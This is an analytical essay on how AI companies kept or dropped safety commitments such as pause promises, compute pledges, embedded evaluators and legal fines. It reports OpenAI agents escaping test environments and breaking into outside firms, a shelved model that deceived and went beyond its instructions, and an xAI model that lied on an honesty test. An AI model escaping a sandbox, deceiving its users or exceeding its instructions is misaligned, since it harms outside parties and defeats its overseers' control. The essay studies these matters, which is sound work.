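A government could solve the antitrust problem by permitting coordination, or avoid it by imposing the same duty on every company. A legal duty also adds a penalty for breaking the promise and makes keeping it less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals have to slow down too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among companies and for government measures that "shift incentives" and help with monitoring. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace development.

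California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, only the European maximum, $1.5 billion, could plausibly outweigh the cost of a pause. The Californian maximum is 0.002 percent of that revenue.

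The law can enforce both kinds of promise, but a fixed fine per violation works particularly well for gradual ones. If a court counted each missed step as a separate violation, missing ten steps could cost a company up to ten times as much as breaking one promise to pause. The fine for each missed step would be the same however small the step. California's fine has the right form but is far too small. To enforce a threshold-triggered promise, a fine must exceed the full cost of pausing, and a court must be able to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

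A law that holds companies to their own policies also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, complained that it was weaker than the company's main policy and contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Under it, Anthropic can miss a gradual or threshold-triggered target in its more ambitious policy without necessarily breaking the law. A legal minimum that applied to every company would be harder to avoid.

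### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began carrying out its September commitment to embedded evaluators by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team had six members, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Other companies have begun to follow. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

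When a commitment depends on a threshold, evaluators can dispute a company's reading of its own tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. But evaluators cannot stop a company from changing what a threshold means. On 8 July Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research, which had proved difficult to pin down. Under the new definition, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

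Evaluators make it more likely that somebody will notice when a company falls slightly short of a ramp. They can also measure the pace of development, which a ramp tied to AI progress would need. On the day METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. Such a contrast can embarrass a company even if it has broken no specific promise.

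The same assessment also shows how much control the company keeps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and freely state its main conclusions about risk. But without that evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and they may find it hard to use its figures to check a precise schedule.

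Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this trust is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that METR's staff would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants, that there are too few of them, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Money could also become a problem, because Anthropic wants evaluators who hold none of its equity and do not depend on it financially, but it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding this work and that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should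 report it.

Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, unlike the banking supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators. Evaluators without that power can still help with a gradual commitment, because its main weakness is that small breaches are hard to see. To hide its shortfalls, a company would have to mislead the evaluators or throw them out, and throwing them out would be as conspicuous as breaking a promise to pause. Evaluators help less with a threshold-triggered commitment, because a company that releases a model it promised to withhold does so in public, and they cannot make it stop.

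Evaluators may be most useful when combined with matching promises. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its confidentiality rules allowed, it could tell each company whether the other had taken the latest step it promised, without revealing how either builds its models.

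## What companies did when a pause was called for

How much embedded evaluators will have to report depends on how companies act when a promise becomes hard to keep. Several companies faced this situation between May 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic installed the safeguards it had promised, but nine months later it withdrew its promise to pause. Other companies argued that a threshold or rule did not apply to a particular model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work.

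### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was a stricter set, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had promised to pause if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and did not have to pause. The safeguards include filters on requests and answers, limits on who gets access, and security to protect the model's weights. Anthropic later wrote that it had managed this alone and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", though it gave no figure.

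The company adopted the safeguards because of a capability threshold, even though nobody had shown that the model had crossed it. This is probably the best example so far of a trigger commitment working as its supporters hoped. But the commitment was fairly easy to keep, because the company could afford the safeguards and lost little ground to rivals by adopting them.

Anthropic had also relaxed the standard about a week before the activation. Version 2.2 of its policy no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, roughly employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Such people are hard to guard against, and the original requirement may have been too strict for this level. Still, anyone checking whether Anthropic met its security standard on time is using the relaxed version.

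Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's requirements had changed "somewhat when inconvenient". He thought a company that openly abandons a commitment shows more integrity than one that quietly edits its policy just before a release.

Anthropic's ASL-4 level never became a usable trigger for a pause. In 2023, the company deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about what such models could do. Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards and that version 3 of the policy no longer mentions them. Without clear standards, nobody outside the company could have checked whether it kept a promise to pause until the ASL-4 safeguards were ready.

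### A promise withdrawn

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the general promise to pause. In the 2023 version, Anthropic had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. It had also said publicly that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

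Anthropic attributed the change partly to its ambiguous test results and partly to politics, which had turned toward competitiveness and growth while governments moved slowly on safety. The safeguards at the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND had written that the security needed to stop the most capable attackers' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

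These reasons don't fully explain the withdrawal. Anthropic had promised to have the safeguards or pause, and a company that cannot build a safeguard can still pause. Its case therefore also depends on its claim that a careful company makes the world less safe if it stops while others continue. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

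The new version changed much more about future safeguards than about existing ones.

| | Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Promised, with an exception for careless rivals | Promised only in situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from state attackers | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
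| Automated AI research | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risk acceptable | Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument about the risk |
| How far ahead the policy sets safeguards | Two levels | One level |

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. Their first reaction to the new version was rather negative, but their view improved as they studied the reports and plans that came with it. They still find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it now makes unconditionally, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections.

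Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that it thinks pose significantly more risk than its public ones. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for the coming months and years. One goal is to start unusually ambitious security research projects. Another is to find a way of attacking its own systems that works better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress, but that the goals are not hard commitments.

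The roadmap moves Anthropic partway from a trigger commitment to a ramp, since the work starts now instead of waiting for a test result. But it has no schedule of rising effort, as a ramp would, and Anthropic sets the goals and assesses its own progress. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation, because if no company can realistically be careful alone, only a rule that applies to all of them will work.

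Karnofsky's defence goes further than Anthropic's official one. He thinks binding commitments are a mistake when a company knows too little to choose them well, because it may later regret them. He had expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, as other projects he had worked on did. His 2024 primer suggested that early commitments could include escape clauses. He says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause. According to thezvi, these apparently do not include being unable to protect a model's weights from theft, even if the model could dramatically speed up AI research.

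### Whether people were told the policy was binding

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Some said they aimed to secure the company's systems against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. Habryka had been asking because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. The employees disputed that Anthropic had made that promise, but told him he should hold the company to the policy.

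Most of those conversations were private, but thezvi reproduces one public exchange. A critic had written that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the promise from the policy's second page, and called the criticism exceedingly lazy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 the market's probability was near zero.

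After the withdrawal, Hubinger said he had been describing where the lines were and had never claimed that they would stay there. This is a fair account of his words, and the policy had always allowed revisions and made an exception for reckless rivals. But a reader who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do, and he gave no hint that the company might rewrite the conditions for a pause before it met them.

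Karnofsky grants that some people probably relied on the promise, though he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says Anthropic employees justified their work to him in 2022 by saying the company would not push the frontier, and later by pointing to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund conclude that many people took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

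The two sides partly agree. Habryka thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable, given what Anthropic is trying to do, and that the company was right to abandon it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling, but not because of an old document. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who defends the new version, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic made an honest forecasting error or accepted years of goodwill for a promise it should have known it would not keep.

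Either way, the withdrawal makes the company's other promises less credible. A promise to act at a distant threshold reassures people only if they expect the company to leave the promise in place until then. Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to pause, and it explained its reasons publicly. That was better than breaking the promise at the threshold, but it means nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have kept it.

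### Thresholds that companies read narrowly

A company can also keep its threshold and argue that a model falls outside it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety policies with risk thresholds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft of mostly placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller policy in August, six months after its deadline.

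In its August policy, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

This defence has some merit. A test of false statements may reveal little about a tool that mainly writes software, and a sensible policy might set a different limit for it. But for outsiders to take that exception seriously, xAI would have had to write it before testing the model. Gallagher also argues that the danger of losing control is greater with coding agents, because they act in the world as well as answering questions. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

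xAI's threshold was a simple number, and the model exceeded it by almost 22 percentage points. This result was clear, whereas ambiguous evidence caused much of the trouble with Anthropic's thresholds. There was still disagreement about which models xAI's threshold covered. xAI released the model and apparently faced no consequences except some criticism.

Gallagher describes similar disputes at OpenAI and Google. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyberattack ability. The critics say that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher,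 read the policy and found no ambiguity.

The dispute with Google concerned what counts as a new model. Google's policy calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Deep Think supposedly ran on, had scored 31.1 percent. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had run further evaluations and found the update safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model.

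These accounts come from a critic who wants stricter laws, and the companies might tell them differently. Still, each dispute was about how to interpret the company's own text, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle it before the model went on sale. Under a ramp, a company that wanted to avoid its next increase in safety effort could still argue about which projects count as safety work, much as xAI argued about which models count as deployed assistants. But fewer products would depend on the answer, so the company would have less reason to argue.

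### OpenAI's halts

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" capability threshold for cyberattacks in its *Preparedness Framework*. That level includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches "Critical". Astra had played no part in the July breach.

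OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place and pause internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Like Anthropic in May 2025, it treated doubt as a reason to act. OpenAI's response also affected internal development, which few earlier promises had done in practice.

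Eleven days later, OpenAI announced wider measures. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it was preparing for release, to secure and test its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described the company as slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

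It is hard to separate the effects of the breach from those of the threshold. The breach probably explains most of the two-week pause, since the pause gave OpenAI time to repair the kind of environment its agents had escaped from. The slower work on Astra follows more directly from the threshold. Without the breach, OpenAI might still have slowed Astra, but it would have had less reason to interrupt the training of other models. A company that has just had to explain a break-in to the public will also find it harder to argue against acting on a cyberattack threshold.

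The threshold delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical level and launched it that month, less than eight weeks after the company's first warning. This is consistent with a trigger commitment, which lets development continue once the safeguards are ready. But OpenAI also decided when they were ready, and Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company was rewriting its framework during the same weeks.

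In late September OpenAI had to pause training again, after its agents escaped another supposedly secure environment the weekend before, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The security upgrades made during the first pause, which followed the July breach, had not been enough. A pause of fixed length can easily end before the repairs work, which should not happen if the pause lasts until a safeguard passes a demanding test that resembles what the agents will actually do.

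Two days after Kahn's report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first.

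This decision probably cost OpenAI more than the training pause did. The company gave up a finished or nearly finished product that people expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). This main selling point was closely related to the model's main fault, since a model that works longer without supervision has more chances to exceed its instructions. The loss was limited because OpenAI had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

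The shelved model failed alignment tests, which measure how a model behaves, whereas the published thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. The public does not know exactly what standard OpenAI set or how far short the model fell. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, so without the press the public might have learned of it later or not at all. Other companies may have quietly dropped models for similar reasons, in which case the public record understates how often companies stop.

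### Anthropic's halts

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had halted work at three stages. News reports tended to conflate the three. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks in Amodei's essay refer to pretraining.

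Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that block misuse. It delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

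Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining in advance to hold itself to a higher standard, and not because of a safety or security incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. No published threshold triggered the delay either. The decision still closely resembles a trigger commitment, because training may begin only once a condition holds, but Anthropic chose the condition shortly before applying it and has not published a test for it. Anthropic alone judges whether the condition has been met, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

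Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. These are upper limits, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it delays pretraining. Troubles in the autumn may also have slowed OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, by a similar amount.

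Anthropic's shares, which had been listed on the Nasdaq for less than two weeks, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The previous week they had dipped below their initial price of $83, according to The Straits Times. One day's trading cannot show why the price rose, and the essay contained plenty of other news. But the rise weakens the idea that investors will always punish a company for pausing, at least when the pause is short and the company presents it as planned.

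Some readers doubted the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that the company was also moving researchers from capability work to safety, which is a sacrifice, and that lying about a pause would be reckless because any employee could expose it. The evaluators inside Anthropic could help settle the question by checking what its machines were doing in December, but it would be much harder to establish what the company would have done without the new standard.

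Anthropic was also under unusual pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. There were also rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption with AI, though it did not confirm them and some experts thought the claims overblown. None of this shows that Amodei misdescribed his motives, but it gave the company many reasons to look careful, so its own account is not enough to establish why it acted carefully.

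Anthropic used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. If many were serious, Anthropic had been developing frontier models on systems with major security flaws, and its decision to wait looks sensible but like one it should have made sooner.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Dario Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This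 is the broadest promise to stop that the company still makes, and it depends entirely on what its leaders believe.

Amodei has suggested that lawmakers could slow AI either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. He said he preferred the second approach because it rewards companies for building the safeguards, and he proposed that a federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted, as Johnson reports. This plan resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but it would bind all companies, and an outsider would judge when it applied.

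### Short halts with different causes

The halts of 2026 varied in what stopped and why.

| What the company halted | For how long | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training, in August and again in September | Two weeks for the first pause | Agents escaping test environments, and possibly Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI: normal development of Astra | Less than eight weeks from first warning to launch | A capability threshold |
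| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though a successor followed in November | Results of alignment tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard set by management |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Management's judgement of the filters |

Both companies can evidently stop quickly. OpenAI interrupted training within weeks of the breach and cancelled a major release shortly before it was due. This is evidence against the view that large AI companies are too slow to halt anything, though stopping a training run requires much less reorganisation than moving half a company's resources to safety.

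There is much weaker evidence that a company will stop because it promised to. Only the slower work on Astra followed clearly from a published capability threshold. The Responsible Scaling Policy contained the longest-standing written promise to pause, but Anthropic removed that promise before it had ever led to a pause. The company then halted pretraining without any such promise. A defender of the February decision could say this shows the promise was unnecessary, because responsible managers will stop when they see a reason to. A critic could answer that managers have so far stopped only for as long as they could do so comfortably.

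The critic has the stronger argument for now, because no halt has been long enough to test the defender's claim. Under the old policy, a pause could have lasted until Anthropic could protect its model weights from states, which might have taken years. Six weeks is short even for a company that expects its rivals to catch up within months. In April, thezvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay after which the company's shares rose doesn't clearly meet that standard, though an extension well beyond January might.

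The halts also happened close together, after a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and politicians began to promise regulation. Stopping was probably easier then than ever before, since customers, voters and employees were asking for more caution. A written promise matters most when that pressure is absent and a company would rather continue. The cases from quieter times are less encouraging. In August 2025, xAI released a model that exceeded its limit. Six months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise, and OpenAI and Google were defending narrow readings of their policies.

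The halts in the second half of 2026 somewhat resembled the series of small pauses Cotra imagined, with development continuing slowly between them, which offers supporters of gradual commitments some comfort. But the companies did not plan the series. Each halt began when something went wrong or a manager became worried, and nothing obliges either company to make the next one longer. A halt also leaves a company's safety share unchanged unless the company moves people or computing power to safety.

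## What became of pledges to devote resources to safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise to move people and computing power to safety work in July 2023, two months before Anthropic first promised to pause. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), committed the company to using 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This promise should have been easier to keep than a promise to pause, because OpenAI could keep it without testing a model for dangerous abilities or halting anything.

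### The Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the new team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. First they would have to train it on tasks that people cannot easily grade, using other AI systems to help with the grading. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. This was an early version of the plan that Cotra later attributed to all the leading companies, and it relied far more on compute than on staff.

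The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received close to 20 percent. They said it got much less, through the ordinary compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

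These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman soon returned as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. A leadership quarrel might be peculiar to OpenAI, but an early shortage would be more worrying for other companies because it would mean that a public promise carried little weight against other teams' requests. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully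 for its allocation, although a guaranteed share is supposed to make such an advocate unnecessary.

At least eight more safety researchers had left OpenAI by late August 2024, including co-founder John Schulman, Fortune (2024) reported. They presumably took with them some of the know-how that the company would have needed to restart the reassigned team's work.

### What the 20 percent meant

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent in each. It could even have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

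The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company added chips, the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total. Suppose the chips it had secured by then provided 100 units of compute a year, and its total capacity doubled every year after that. The safety share would then be:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
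| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 units a year, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Even on the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, the share of resources devoted to safety falls by seven-eighths in three years, whereas a gradually increasing commitment would have raised it. On the least generous reading, a team that received 1 or 2 percent in its first year was roughly on schedule. OpenAI may therefore have violated the intent of its promise without breaking its terms, since the four years do not end until July 2027.

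The pledge is only a partial test of ramp commitments, because it set no interim targets before 2027 that could have exposed a shortfall early. The public learned about the shortage from unhappy insiders instead. The episode does show that publicly pledging a large amount of compute is not enough to get it to the team that needs it, even when a co-founder leads that team.

Later descriptions of the promise also changed its terms. Senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, which was more than the company had promised (U.S. Senate, 2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company" (quoted in Dataconomy, 2024). Taken literally, his version enlarged the promise by omitting the four-year period and the July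 2023 cut-off, but it also let OpenAI count every kind of safety work. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI again limited the commitment to compute it had already secured, spread it over several years, and maintained that it had never been meant for one team.

OpenAI's 2023 statement that it expected many teams to contribute gives that last point some support. But OpenAI reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Counting those efforts towards the 20 percent would make the promise much easier to meet. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it is on course under any of these definitions.

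OpenAI's more recent promises mostly lack numbers. In August 2026, it said it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research" and that safety and alignment work would be the first to move into its newly secured research environments. It has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute created for independent research. Outsiders can easily verify a grant, but this one does little to replace a promise of a fifth of the company's chips.

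### Calls for a third

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023, three months after OpenAI's pledge, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Because this amount would grow with the budget, it would not shrink as a proportion, as OpenAI's pledge does. The figure is higher than OpenAI's and also higher than the 25 percent that ptd and the AI Futures Project later proposed for compute.

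No leading AI company appears to have adopted the one-third target or any other minimum share of its total research budget. The closest published comparison is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research and development compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. That estimate leaves out salaries, which are also part of a research budget. For example, if a company spends 80 percent of its research budget on compute and 20 percent on staff, and devotes 6 percent of the compute and a third of the staff to safety, then safety gets about 11.5 percent of the budget. The company could still truthfully say that a third of its research staff work on safety.

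A shortage of compute does not explain why companies have not devoted more of it to safety. Under the formula for the gradual shift from 5 to 50 percent, a company could raise safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent to a third without reducing the compute for other research if the total grew by 41 percent. This would take less than six months at the example's growth rate of 25 percent a quarter. But other teams would have to give up nearly all of their expected growth during that time, and rivals might not do the same.

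### Anthropic's graded goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets non-binding goals for results instead of promising a share of resources for safety. Anthropic (2026) hopes the roadmap will get departments to cooperate on work that no single team could finish. The company keeps a dated log of changes, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that has been finished or altered.

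| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started |
| Finish the first stage of both projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026, later 30 September for both | "Broadly achieved" |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
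| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Strengthen internal security broadly | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with new areas added |
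| Propose policies on embedded evaluators and on the pace of AI | 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 | Newly added |

The most convincing result concerns jailbreaks, because Anthropic had already chosen the comparison in February. It built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of people in its bug bounty programme. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic met the goal almost three months early. The result is also a little alarming, since an attacker with a similar system could presumably find ways past the filters just as quickly.

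Other results are harder to judge. Ten days before the first stage of one security project was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline by four and a half months, saying it had moved the staff to broader security improvements that would do more good. That may well have been the right decision, and Anthropic has said it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot carry it out, but outsiders cannot easily tell a change of priorities from a failure to deliver. When Anthropic finished the project, it had built prototypes to find out how much extreme security would slow its staff down, but it had not concentrated on the physical security that the original goal included.

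The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic kept the document up to date and reported how well its models followed it, but tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also sensibly stopped routine checks of training data samples, because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Since October, the roadmap's only dated goal for alignment has been a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

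Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap, but all full-time employees can read the full version, which should make it risky to claim success falsely. But the roadmap doesn't commit the company to a number of staff or an amount of compute, so Anthropic could meet every goal while devoting a smaller share of its resources to safety.

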